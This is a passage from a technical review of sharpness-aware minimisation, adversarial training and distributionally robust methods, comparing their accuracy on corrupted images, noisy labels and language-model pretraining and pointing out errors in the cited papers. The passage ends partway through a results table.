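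Mathematically, this makes SAM a form of DRO, but every model in the ball is evaluated on the original training examples in their original proportions. Nguyen and colleagues used the idea to design a variant that takes two successive uphill steps, each based on half of the batch, with some random noise. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 reached 76.5% accuracy with ordinary training, 78.7% with SAM and 81.2% with the new method. Their main experiments used ordinary test images, so they provide no evidence about corrupted ones.

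### Eight versions of SAM on four shifts

Schapiro and Zhao compared the original SAM and seven variants with Adam, a popular version of gradient descent. They trained small networks on one distribution and tested them on another without further training. The table gives accuracy after the shift, in per cent.

| Shift from training to test data | Adam | SAM | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, rotated by 60 degrees | 25.3 | 26.1 | 27.2 (FisherSAM) |
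| Handwritten digits, with every pixel value raised by 1 | 85.0 | 93.9 | 96.5 (FisherSAM) |
| Forest sites near water, then sites far from it | 69.8 | 72.3 | 73.6 (FriendlySAM) |
| School portraits from the earliest years, then the latest | 86.4 | 87.8 | 90.8 (FriendlySAM) |

FisherSAM uses an estimate of the curvature to shape the uphill move. FriendlySAM removes the part of the move common to all batches, leaving the part specific to the current batch.

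Schapiro and Zhao report that SAM beat Adam by a relative 4.76% on average, or about 3.4 percentage points, and that the strongest variants beat it by 8.01%, or about 5.4 points. The larger figure is based on the best variant for each dataset, which an engineer could not pick without seeing the test results. FriendlySAM on its own beat Adam by 5.1 points.

Most of SAM's average gain came from the brightened digits. Its gain on the other three datasets averaged only 1.6 points. Brightening is the closest of the four shifts to a common corruption, but it is also extreme, since the original pixel values ran from 0 to 1. On the rotated digits, the difference between SAM and Adam was smaller than the variation between runs.

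The comparison also favoured SAM. Adam ran at its default learning rate of 0.001, while the SAM methods used 0.01. Schapiro and Zhao tried five perturbation radii for SAM. Both methods made the same number of passes through the data, so SAM used about twice the computation. We therefore can't tell how much of the gain came from the uphill move.

A second experiment gave the networks unlabelled data from stages between the two distributions, such as digits rotated by gradually increasing angles. At each stage, the network labelled the new examples and then trained on its own labels. Accuracy on the fully rotated digits rose to 93.8% with Adam and 94.5% with SAM. The intermediate data helped far more with rotation than any version of SAM did. Across the four datasets, SAM's advantage shrank to about 0.7 points.

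None of these tests used training data with a few corrupted images among many clean ones. Plain SAM does poorly in that setting, as a later section explains.

### Wrong labels and small training sets

In *A Universal Class of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms*, Tahmasebi, Soleymani and colleagues (2024) report results on a dataset they call CIFAR10-C, in which the images are intact but 20% of the training labels are wrong. It is not the corrupted-image benchmark CIFAR-10-C, despite the name.

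With those wrong labels, a ResNet-18 network was 82.8% accurate with ordinary training and 85.4% accurate with SAM. SAM mainly penalises the largest curvature. A new variant, Frob-SAM, penalises the squares of all the curvatures and reached 87.6%. On CIFAR-100 with the same share of wrong labels, SAM improved accuracy by two percentage points over ordinary training, and Frob-SAM improved it by slightly less.

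SAM's objective gives no example extra weight, whether it is mislabelled or merely rare. DRO methods such as CVaR, by contrast, can concentrate weight on mislabelled examples.

SAM was less useful when data were scarce. With only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, accuracy was 75.0% with ordinary training and 73.0% with SAM, but results varied enough between runs that the difference may be due to chance. SAM also did no better than ordinary training on reduced versions of two other datasets.

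### Do flatter models generalise better?

Sharpness is hard to measure because two models can make identical predictions and have very different sharpness. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, $a$ and $b$, and its loss is $(ab-1)^2$. The weights $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$ both have a product of 1, so they give the same predictions. But the sum of the loss's curvatures along $a$ and $b$ is $2(a^2+b^2)$, which is 4 for the first pair and about 200 for the second. The same problem occurs in networks with ReLU activations, where multiplying the weights in one layer and dividing those in the next by the same positive number can leave the output unchanged.

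Adaptive sharpness removes this ambiguity by letting each weight move in proportion to its size. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether it predicts which models do well on new data. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the sharper of two models always has the higher error and −1 if it always has the lower error. If flatness helps, the correlation should be clearly positive.

Their first group contained 56 vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Error on ordinary ImageNet test images ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, but sharpness did not predict which models had lower error. It was no better a predictor on three shifted test sets, which contained artistic renditions, sketches and unusually difficult photographs. The correlation between sharpness and error was close to zero or negative, depending on whether they first rescaled the models' outputs.

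The clearest result against flatness came from 72 versions of CLIP, an image model pretrained on a much larger dataset than ImageNet. All but one were trained further on ImageNet, with different settings. Flatter models consistently had higher error on all three shifted test sets. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that the learning rate is a likely reason. A high learning rate tends to produce a flatter model, but it also changes more of the features that CLIP learned during pretraining, and those features make it robust.

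Sharpness was no better at predicting the behaviour of language models. Fifty versions of BERT, trained with different random seeds, had similar error on ordinary sentence pairs. On one set of unusual pairs, their error ranged from about 45% to 95%, but its correlation with sharpness never exceeded 0.04.

To check whether large datasets or transformers were the cause, the researchers trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, some with SAM. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, sharper models had higher error. Across all the ResNets, however, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on how they measured sharpness. The trend was even less clear on common corruptions, the kind of shift most relevant to foggy photographs.

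These comparisons are between finished models, so they don't show that SAM is useless. SAM can improve robustness even if sharpness is a poor predictor of it. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe SAM as particularly useful for vision transformers, citing earlier work by Chen, Hsieh and Gong, who found that ordinary training leaves these networks in very sharp minima. The correlations undermine the usual explanation of why SAM works, and the hope that an engineer could choose a robust model by measuring its sharpness.

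### Explanations other than flatness

If flatness does not explain SAM's gains, something else in its updates must. Among the proposals from other researchers that Schapiro and Zhao summarise is that SAM learns features in a more balanced way. For example, a network that recognises stop signs almost entirely by their colour will fail when fog washes the colour out, while one that also uses their shape may still succeed. This would plausibly explain why SAM helps with some shifts and not others, since the benefit depends on whether the additional features survive the corruption.

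SAM also appears to make individual mislabelled examples harder to memorise by limiting how strongly a network's output responds to changes in its weights. Other studies have found that SAM produces simpler features with fewer active units, or that it can avoid fitting noise in settings where ordinary training fits it harmfully.

None of these accounts requires the final model to be in an especially flat region, and none gives a guarantee for any particular shift. Schapiro and Zhao leave a tighter bound that includes such effects to future work.

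### What the second gradient costs

SAM computes two gradients for each update, so training takes roughly twice as much computation as ERM. Mądry and colleagues' version of AT takes much more, with seven extra gradients per update. SAM needs no extra labels and adds one setting to tune, the radius.

Several of the variants that Schapiro and Zhao tested try to reduce the cost:

- LookSAM computes the second gradient only once every $k$ updates and reuses part of it in between. With $k=5$, it needs 1.2 gradients per update instead of 2.
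- K-SAM computes both gradients from only the examples with the highest losses in each batch. If it keeps half the batch, the gradients cost about as much as in ordinary training.
- ESAM displaces a random selection of the weights and computes the second gradient only from the examples whose loss rises most.
- NoSAM displaces only the normalisation layers, a small part of the network that rescales its internal signals. It still computes two gradients per update.

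In the tests without intermediate data, all four methods were more accurate than Adam on average. LookSAM averaged 70.8%, compared with 70.0% for SAM and 66.6% for Adam. But LookSAM and K-SAM, which need less computation than SAM, did less well when the networks trained on their own labels. On the rotated digits, LookSAM reached 89.6% and K-SAM 85.1%, well below Adam's 93.8%. K-SAM's focus on high-loss examples may be a particular problem there, because some of the network's own labels were wrong.

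### Why SAM did poorly in language-model pretraining

SAM had some success in fine-tuning language models, but not in pretraining, where a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) found in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* that pretraining with SAM usually gave worse results than with AdamW, the standard method, despite using twice the computation. After 10,000 updates, a model with 24 million parameters had a loss on held-out text of 3.57 with AdamW and 3.59 with SAM.

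They traced the problem to the two ways a model can become less sharp. It can change how its outputs depend on its weights, which they call the functional path, or it can change the outputs themselves so that the loss responds less to them. They call the second way the logit path, after logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

The logit path lets a model reduce sharpness by becoming overconfident. In a choice between two tokens, the curvature of the loss with respect to the score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to one of them. This is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p=0.99$. The curvature doesn't depend on which token is correct, so a model can reduce it just as much by being confidently wrong as by being confidently right. Singh and colleagues found that the two paths were fairly balanced in image models, but that the logit path dominated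 in language models.

Functional-SAM changes how SAM computes its second gradient. By the chain rule, a gradient combines the effect of the weights on the outputs with the effect of the outputs on the loss. SAM computes both effects at the displaced weights, whereas Functional-SAM computes only the first there and the second at the original weights, which removes most of the push towards overconfidence. The best version also scales the uphill move for each weight the way AdamW scales its updates.

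This version had a lower loss than AdamW at every size tested. It reduced the loss from 3.57 to 3.53 for the 24-million-parameter model and from 3.08 to 3.05 for the 1.2-billion-parameter model. The second reduction means the typical probability given to the correct next token rose by about 3%. Plain SAM became numerically unstable at 1.2 billion parameters. When Singh and colleagues increased its radius gradually to prevent this, it only matched AdamW.

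The curvature measurements also support the objection that flatter models are not always better. In a shorter run with the 24-million-parameter model, the largest curvature was 10.6 with AdamW, 2.7 with plain SAM and 6.2 with the modified method. Plain SAM produced the flattest model by this measure, but that model had the highest loss.

The modified method still computes two gradients per update. Singh and colleagues compared it with AdamW after equal numbers of updates, so AdamW used about half the computation. The held-out text also came from the same collection as the training text, so the experiments did not test whether the lower loss carries over to unusual prompts.

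## Adversarial and sharpness-aware training compared on corrupted images

Adversarial training (AT) alters a network's inputs and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) alters its weights, but Yihao Zhang, Hangzhou He and colleagues argue in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* that both may lead it to learn the same features. In their experiments, SAM made image classifiers harder to attack with little or no loss of clean accuracy. They also report that AT can more than halve accuracy on corrupted images, whereas other researchers found that AT improves it as long as the perturbation radius is small. The evidence for improvement is stronger, but AT made networks worse in fog, which is a drawback for the running example.

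### Changing the input or the weights of one layer

A linear layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$. AT adds a change $\delta$ to the input, while SAM adds a change $\Delta$ to the weights:

$$W(x+\delta) = Wx + W\delta, \qquad (W+\Delta)x = Wx + \Delta x$$

Changing a layer's input or its weights shifts the output that the next layer receives. Zhang and colleagues argue that a network that tolerates shifts from one source should also tolerate shifts from the other.

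For a single image, changing the weights can have exactly the same effect on the output as changing the input. With weights $W=(2,1)$ and input $x=(3,1)$, a linear model outputs 7. Raising the first input by 0.1 gives 7.2, and so does changing the weights by $(0.06, 0.02)$. But for another image, $x=(1,3)$, the same input change raises the output by 0.2, while the same weight change raises it by only 0.12. Adversarial training (AT) chooses a separate input change $\delta$ for every image, whereas sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) applies one weight change $\Delta$ to a whole batch, so SAM trains against a much narrower range of shifts.

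The match is closer if the weights change by multiplication, because scaling all the weights attached to one input has the same effect as scaling that input, whatever the image. *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations* (2024) trains with such perturbations and reports better accuracy on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, with no loss on clean images. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) argues that data augmentation, by flattening the loss around each input, also flattens it around the weights.

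### A toy model with one strong feature

Zhang and colleagues also study a classifier that predicts a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label with probability $p$. Each of $n$ weak features follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1.

Suppose $p=0.9$, $n=100$ and $\eta=0.1$. A weak feature has the right sign only 54% of the time, but the sum of all 100 has the right sign 84% of the time. An attacker who can shift every weak feature by 0.05 reduces this to 69%. A shift of 0.05 can't change the sign of the strong feature, so in this model that feature is safe from attack.

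The best classifier gives all the weak features the same weight, which Zhang and colleagues set to 1. The strong feature has weight $w_1$, and the ratio $W_R = w_1/n$ measures how much the classifier relies on it. For ordinary training and for AT with radius $\epsilon$, they derive

$$W_R^{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{\ln p - \ln(1-p)}{2n\eta}, \qquad W_R^{\text{AT}} = \frac{\ln p - \ln(1-p)}{2n(\eta-\epsilon)}$$

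With $\epsilon=0.05$, the ratio is about 0.110 for ordinary training and 0.220 for AT. AT raises accuracy under attack from 87.8% to 90.1%. Clean accuracy falls from 93.0% to 91.1% because AT partly ignores the information in the weak features.

For SAM, they prove that the ratio is higher than with ordinary training, and estimate it as $W_R^{\text{ordinary}}(1+\tfrac{2}{3}\epsilon^2)$ for a small radius. A radius of 0.5 would give 0.128, but the ratio can be at most 0.115, because the proof moves only $w_1$ and SAM's solution has to lie within 0.5 of the ordinary optimum of 10.99. The error comes from a missing factor of $1/(2n)$ in an exponent. Restoring it changes the estimate to $W_R^{\text{ordinary}}(1+\epsilon^2/3n)$, or about 0.110, which is less than 0.1% above ordinary training.

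So SAM shifts the classifier towards the strong feature, but by a negligible amount. Like sharpness, the size of the shift depends on the arbitrary scale of the weights. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis does not carry over directly to networks with several layers, but they believe the insight still holds for them. The case for SAM as a defence therefore rests on their experiments.

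### SAM against very small attacks

The main experiments used PreActResNet-18, a small residual network, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. SGD is plain gradient descent on small batches.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
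| SGD | 94.5 | 31.7 | 76.5 | 11.4 |
| Adam | 93.9 | 13.9 | 76.0 | 3.4 |
| SAM, radius 0.1 | 95.4 | 43.6 | 77.7 | 19.6 |
| SAM, radius 0.2 | 95.5 | 48.1 | 78.8 | 20.2 |
| SAM, radius 0.3 | 95.4 | 47.8 | 78.7 | 22.6 |
| SAM, radius 0.4 | 94.7 | 51.8 | 78.7 | 25.4 |
| AT, limit of 8/255 per pixel value | 84.5 | 79.5 | 58.3 | 52.4 |
| AT, Euclidean limit of 128/255 | 89.2 | 84.8 | 64.2 | 57.5 |

On CIFAR-100, SAM at radius 0.4 was 14.5 points more accurate than Euclidean AT on clean images but 32.1 points less accurate under attack. Zhang and colleagues recommend SAM as a lightweight substitute for AT when clean accuracy matters most. They highlight the rise in accuracy from 3.4% with Adam to 25.4% with SAM, but switching from Adam to SGD without SAM raised it to 11.4%, more than a third of that gain.

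These attacks are very weak, with a Euclidean limit of 32/255, or about 0.125. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image, that changes each value by about 0.6 on a scale of 0 to 255. At the usual limit of 0.5, which is four times as large, an ordinary network has an accuracy of 0.0% on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in *RobustBench* (2020). Zhang and colleagues give no results for SAM at that strength.

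AT also looks better with a smaller radius. On CIFAR-100, training with a Euclidean limit of 16/255 gave 74.3% accuracy on clean images and 57.9% under attack. Its clean accuracy was 4.4 points lower than that of SAM at 0.4, but its accuracy under attack was more than twice as high. An engineer who cares about both would probably prefer AT at this radius.

The paper gives SAM's CIFAR-10 result at radius 0.3 as 47.8% in one table and 57.8% in another. The lower number is probably correct, because it matches the average over seven attacks printed in the same row and is close to the results for neighbouring radii.

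SAM also helped some networks more than others. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, SAM raised accuracy under attack from 31.7% to 43.6% for the small residual network, but only from 39.6% to 42.0% for a wider one and from 21.3% to 24.2% for a vision transformer.

SAM did better relative to AT on text. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to classify film reviews, then attacked it by replacing words. SAM reduced the success rate of one attack from 22.7% to 17.1% and of another from 84.1% to 74.5%. Adding examples from the first attack to the training set protected the model against that attack about as well as SAM did, but raised the success rate of the other to 86.8%.

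### Three conflicting results on common corruptions

To test corruptions such as fog or sensor noise, which none of these attacks resembles, Zhang and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C. Ordinary training with SGD scored 34.9%, while AT scored 15.7% or 23.1%, depending on the type of limit. Klim Kireev, Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion had reported the opposite in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, where AT raised accuracy on the same benchmark from 74.6% to 83.4%. Rusak, Schott and colleagues found in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) that AT lowered accuracy by about ten points on the larger images of ImageNet-C.

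| Study | Corrupted images | Severity | AT radius | Ordinary training | AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-10-C, 9 types, 1,000 images | 3 only | 8/255 per pixel value | 34.9 | 15.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same | 3 only | Euclidean, 128/255 | 34.9 | 23.1 |
| Kireev and colleagues | CIFAR-10-C, 15 types | Average of 1 to 5 | 1/255 per pixel value, tuned | 74.6 | 82.7 |
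| Kireev and colleagues | The same | Average of 1 to 5 | Euclidean, 0.1, tuned | 74.6 | 83.4 |
| Rusak and colleagues | ImageNet-C, 15 types | Average of 1 to 5 | Ready-made models, not tuned | 39.2 | 29.1 |

The difference in radius can't explain the conflict on CIFAR-10-C, because Kireev and colleagues also trained the same type of network with a Euclidean limit of 0.5, almost exactly 128/255, and it scored 79.4%. Severity can't explain it either, because their ordinary network scored 76.2% at severity 3, more than twice the 34.9% that Zhang and colleagues report.

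The choice of corruptions doesn't help, because the two papers disagree just as much about individual ones. On brightened images, ordinary training scored 93.3% in one and 63.7% in the other. With AT at a Euclidean limit of about 0.5, the scores were 85.4% and 25.8%. For JPEG compression, they were 86.7% and 25.4%. (Kireev and colleagues average these over all five severities, but that makes little difference on this scale.)

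The most likely explanation is that Zhang and colleagues prepared or scored the corrupted images differently. Their network trained with the per-pixel limit was 84.5% accurate on clean images but only 11.6% to 18.2% accurate on each of the nine corruptions, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Mild and serious corruptions rarely reduce accuracy by such similar amounts. A mistake affecting every corrupted image, such as scaling the pixel values incorrectly, could produce this pattern, although nothing in the paper confirms it. The results from Kireev and colleagues also agree with *RobustBench*, which lists one of their models at 84.1% accuracy on the same corruptions.

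The same doubt applies to the SAM results. In the appendix, plain SAM averaged between 32.0% and 33.9% at its four radii, always slightly below SGD. Two variants did better, at 36.7% and 36.3%, which Zhang and colleagues present as a sign of SAM's potential for real-world robustness. But the differences are small for a test on 1,000 images, and whatever lowered the other scores presumably affected these too.

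The other two papers probably disagree because of the radius, the maximum size of the perturbations used in training. Rusak and colleagues tested published adversarially trained models. Adversarial training had lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by 14.7 points on clean images, from 75.2% to 60.5%, but by only 10.1 points on corrupted images. Kireev and colleagues argue that earlier negative results came from using such models without adjusting the radius. In their tests on CIFAR-10-C, the standard per-pixel limit of 8/255 gave 73.8% accuracy, slightly worse than ordinary training, while 1/255 gave 82.7%. *Survival of the Fittest Perturbations* (2024) is among the later papers that use the smaller value.

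Tuning the radius helped much less on larger images than on CIFAR-10-C. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with full-size photographs, Euclidean AT with the best radius raised accuracy on corrupted images from 47.5% to 48.4% and hardly changed clean accuracy. A small radius therefore avoided the harm that Rusak and colleagues saw.

### Better on noise, worse in fog

The averages hide large differences between corruptions. The next table gives the accuracy of the networks that Kireev and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with different Euclidean limits. A limit of 0 means ordinary training.

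| Corruption | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Glass blur | 56.6 | 62.7 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| JPEG compression | 79.3 | 86.0 | 90.2 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
| Frost | 80.6 | 84.4 | 86.9 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Low contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

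AT made the network less accurate in fog even at the smallest limit, and accuracy in fog fell by 11 points at the limit with the best average. In Rusak and colleagues' tests, it fell from 45.8% to 5.8% for one ready-made model and from 49.1% to 4.6% for the other. One plausible reason is that AT teaches a network to ignore faint patterns, because an attacker can easily alter them. Fog and low contrast make all patterns faint, including the useful ones.

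The gains on other corruptions are also surprising, because these corruptions move images much further than the perturbations used in training. The best Euclidean limit on those perturbations was 0.1, yet JPEG compression moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 1.6 to 2.4 and Gaussian noise by about 2.2 to 5.3. Resistance to attacks doesn't extend nearly so far beyond the training radius. Kireev and colleagues suggest that pushing the nearest point of the decision boundary away from an image also pushes the boundary away in most other directions. Noise moves the image in a more or less random direction, so it must move it much further to cause an error than an attacker who looks for the nearest point.

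AT's advantage over ordinary training on CIFAR-10-C grew with the severity of the corruption, from 3.5 points at severity 1 to 13.9 points at severity 5. AT also reduced the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy on corrupted images from 16.6% to 10.5%.

AdvProp, an earlier method, largely avoided the loss in fog. It trains on clean and adversarial images, with a separate set of normalisation layers for each, and uses only the clean-image set after training. In Kireev and colleagues' tests, it scored 88.2% in fog, almost the same as ordinary training, and 82.9% on average. It still lost 7.8 points on low-contrast images.

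### Random noise as a simpler alternative

Rusak and colleagues got better results from Gaussian noise than from adversarial training. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with noise added to half of the images in each batch. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.2 points. Part of that gain comes from training on Gaussian noise, which is also one of the test corruptions. But accuracy still rose from 42.3% to 47.1% when they excluded all the noise corruptions from the test.

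They then trained a small second network to generate the noise that most increased the classifier's errors, within a fixed overall size, and trained the classifier against it. Unlike ordinary AT, this method learns one distribution of noise for all images instead of a tailored change for each one, which makes it similar to distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Accuracy on the corrupted images, excluding the noise corruptions, was 47.7%. This was only 0.6 points higher than with Gaussian noise, so most of the benefit came from adding noise at all.

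Accuracy on corrupted images depends heavily on the proportion of training images with added noise. On CIFAR-10-C, Kireev and colleagues measured 80.5% accuracy when every training image had added noise and 85.0% when half of them did. With noise on every image, the network specialised in one strength of noise and did worse on both weaker and stronger noise. Adversarial training avoided this problem because its search covers changes of every size up to the limit.

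Kireev and colleagues' own method falls between AT and SAM. It adds worst-case changes to the signals at several layers inside the network, even if no real image could produce them. This approximates a limit on perceptual distance and needs only one extra gradient computation. The method scored 84.1% on CIFAR-10-C. AugMix, which trains on blends of randomly altered copies of each image, scored 86.6% alone and 88.5% when combined with this method. The combination also beat AugMix alone on ImageNet-100, by 2.5 points. AT of this kind is probably most useful as an addition to good data augmentation.

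### Perturbing inputs and weights together

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) combines the two methods. It finds adversarial inputs as AT does, then makes a SAM update on them:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert v\rVert\le\rho} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon} \ell(\theta+v;\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

Setting $\rho=0$ gives adversarial training (AT), and setting $\epsilon=0$ gives sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Perturbing the weights is meant to help because a network can fit its adversarial training images closely and still fail on new ones.

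In Zhang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, adding weight perturbation to Euclidean AT raised clean accuracy from 89.2% to 89.7% and accuracy under attack from 84.8% to 86.3%. With the per-pixel limit, it raised accuracy under attack from 79.5% to 80.1% but lowered clean accuracy from 84.5% to 82.0%. Both versions were far more resistant to attack than SAM but at least five points less accurate on clean images.

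*RobustBench* tested a larger AWP network on CIFAR-10 with the standard Euclidean attack. The network scored 88.5% on clean images and 73.7% under attack. Another AWP network, tested on CIFAR-100 with a per-pixel limit on the attack, scored 60.4% on clean images and 28.9% under attack. Zhang and colleagues did not test AWP on corrupted images, so it is unclear whether weight perturbation would reduce the accuracy that adversarial training loses in fog.

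### Computation and clean accuracy

Zhang and colleagues estimate that AT with a 10-step attack takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary training. SAM takes about twice as much. But the small radii that work best for corruptions don't need ten steps. Kireev and colleagues used a single step, which requires two gradients per update, as SAM does. Training on CIFAR-10 took them 1.3 hours, compared with 0.8 for ordinary training. AT for corruptions therefore takes about as much computation as SAM.

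The one-step shortcut still fails when the per-pixel limit is large. *Survival of the Fittest Perturbations* reports 0% accuracy under attack for a one-step method at limits of 10/255 and 12/255, and Kireev and colleagues switched to ten steps at 8/255 and above.

SAM did not reduce clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radii up to 0.4, and raised it by as much as one point. In the same experiments, AT reduced clean accuracy by 5.3 points with the Euclidean limit and 10.0 points with the per-pixel limit. The drop was much smaller for the AT network that scored best on CIFAR-10-C, from 95.1% to 93.6%.

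Even a loss of 1.5 points matters if corrupted images are rare. That network gained 8.8 points on corrupted images, so it would be more accurate overall than with ordinary training only if more than about 15% of images were corrupted. If 1% were corrupted, as in the example of the 1,000 photographs, overall accuracy would fall by about 1.4 points. If the corruption were fog, AT would lower accuracy on both the clear and the corrupted photographs.

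## SharpDRO for rare, severe image noise

Group DRO gives rare images more weight, but a large network can still memorise them without learning to handle new ones. SAM makes a network less sensitive to changes in its weights but gives rare images no extra weight. *Robust Generalization against Photon-Limited Corruptions via Worst-Case Sharpness Minimization* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) combines the two in SharpDRO, which applies SAM to the group with the highest loss. SharpDRO classified 84.7% of the noisiest CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 78.8% for ordinary training (ERM). Holland and Hamada (2024) found in *Making Robust Generalizers Less Rigid with Soft Ascent-Descent* that the published code differs from the method in the 2023 paper, and that SharpDRO does worse than ERM when the network is small.

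### A training set with about 120 very noisy images

Huang and colleagues assume that noise comes from many small events, such as errors in transmission, and that an image's severity is the number of events that hit it. With an average of one event per image, severity follows a Poisson distribution, in which a share $e^{-1}/s!$ of the images has severity $s$. CIFAR-10 has about 40,000 training images once a fifth are set aside for validation, which gives the following mix:

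| Severity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of images | 36.7% | 36.7% | 18.4% | 6.1% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Number of images | 14,700 | 14,700 | 7,400 | 2,400 | 600 | 120 |

The 120 images with severity 5 amount to about 12 for each of the ten classes. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images but 100 classes, so it has about one such image per class.

Only severe noise is rare in this training set. More than 60% of the images have some corruption, compared with 1% in the example of the 1,000 photographs. A network can therefore learn a good deal about noise from the milder cases, which makes the task easier than learning to handle a hazard that hardly appears in training.

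Huang and colleagues built training sets of this kind from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-30, a 30-class subset of ImageNet. Each set had one of four corruptions: Gaussian noise, JPEG compression, snow or shot noise (the grain that appears in dim photographs). The test images had the same corruption as the training images. Huang and colleagues assumed the Poisson distribution and didn't compare it with the frequency of noise in real photographs. The assumption seems particularly doubtful for snow, because a snowstorm affects many photographs in a row.

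### Why a few images might lead to a sharp minimum

An image can be very noisy in far more ways than 120 examples can cover. Huang and colleagues argue that an overparameterised network can fit all 120 while its loss stays high in the unexplored space around them. A new noisy image will probably fall in that space. Group DRO concentrates on these few images, so in their view it tends to settle in a sharp minimum and generalise badly.

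They support this with plots showing that the loss around a network trained with Group DRO rises more steeply for more severely corrupted images. The sharpness they measured during training also increased with severity.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. When a network is confident and correct, its loss and gradient are both close to zero, so clean images will show low sharpness almost automatically. The argument also mixes two kinds of sharpness, since the unexplored space lies between images, whereas SAM measures how the loss changes when the weights change. The two may be related, but Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness in the weights was a poor predictor of accuracy on shifted data.

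### Applying SAM to the worst group

Let $L_s(\theta)$ be the average loss on images of severity $s$. Huang and colleagues minimise the loss of the worst group plus its sharpness at radius $\rho$. Sharpness is a rise from the current loss, so the current loss cancels out of the sum, which leaves

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert v\rVert_2\le\rho} L_{s^*}(\theta+v), \qquad s^*=\arg\max_s L_s(\theta)$$

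Suppose the loss is 0.2 on clean images and 1.2 on images at severity 5, and the worst small change to the weights raises the severity 5 loss to 1.9. The sharpness of the worst group is 1.9 − 1.2 = 0.7, and the objective is 1.9. Clean images don't affect the objective until their loss becomes the highest.

If every training image has a severity label, SharpDRO updates a weight for each severity group as Group DRO does, then takes a SAM step on the reweighted data.

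The paper's formula for the uphill move contains an error. It gives the move as $\rho\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L)$, which shifts every weight by exactly $\rho$. That is the worst-case move when each weight has its own limit (an l-infinity limit), but the paper limits the move's Euclidean length (an l2 limit). For a gradient of $(3,4)$ and a radius of 0.05, the sign formula gives $(0.05,0.05)$, while the correct move is $(0.03,0.04)$. The discrepancy grows with the size of the network, and with a million weights the sign formula gives a move of length 50, a thousand times the limit. According to Holland and Hamada, the published code uses the correct Euclidean move, so the error probably didn't affect the results.

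Huang and colleagues also prove that training converges, in the sense that the average squared gradient of the worst-case loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. But the proof assumes a radius no larger than $\eta/(2l)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $l$ limits how fast the gradient can change. The experiments used a learning rate of 0.03 and a radius of 0.05, which meet this condition only if $l$ is at most 0.3. Even the loss $\theta^2/2$ has $l=1$, so the guarantee is unlikely to cover a deep network trained with these settings. The proof also doesn't show whether the final minimum is flat.

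### Detecting noisy images without labels

Severity labels are expensive to collect for real photographs, so Huang and colleagues propose a second version that detects noisy images during training. Its score is the drop in the network's confidence when SAM displaces the weights:

$$\omega_i = \max_k f_k(\theta;x_i) - \max_k f_k(\theta+v;x_i)$$

Here $f_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. The score is based on the idea that predictions change more easily on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. Suppose the displacement lowers the network's confidence from 0.95 to 0.93 on a clean image and from 0.80 to 0.60 on a noisy one. Their scores are 0.02 and 0.20. Dividing by the average score of 0.11 gives the clean image a weight of 0.18 and the noisy one a weight of 1.82. SAM already computes the displaced network weights, so the score adds little computation, and SharpDRO doesn't require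 training a second network as JTT does.

After 30 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data, noisier images tended to have higher scores, but the ranges for different severities overlapped. Huang and colleagues explain that the scores shrink as the network learns the noisy images.

The score can be negative when the network misclassifies an image. Suppose there are two classes and the network gives the wrong one a probability of 70%. SAM's uphill move raises the loss, so it might lower the probability of the right class from 30% to 20%. The network's confidence in its wrong answer then rises to 80%, and the score is −0.1. An image that needs extra attention would get a negative weight, and the paper does not explain how the method handles such cases.

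### Results at each severity

All the experiments trained a Wide ResNet-28-2, a convolutional network large enough to fit the training data, for 200 passes through the data, with three runs per method. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise. The last column gives the balanced accuracy, the measure Holland and Hamada use, which is the unweighted mean of the accuracies at the six severities.

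| Method | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Balanced |
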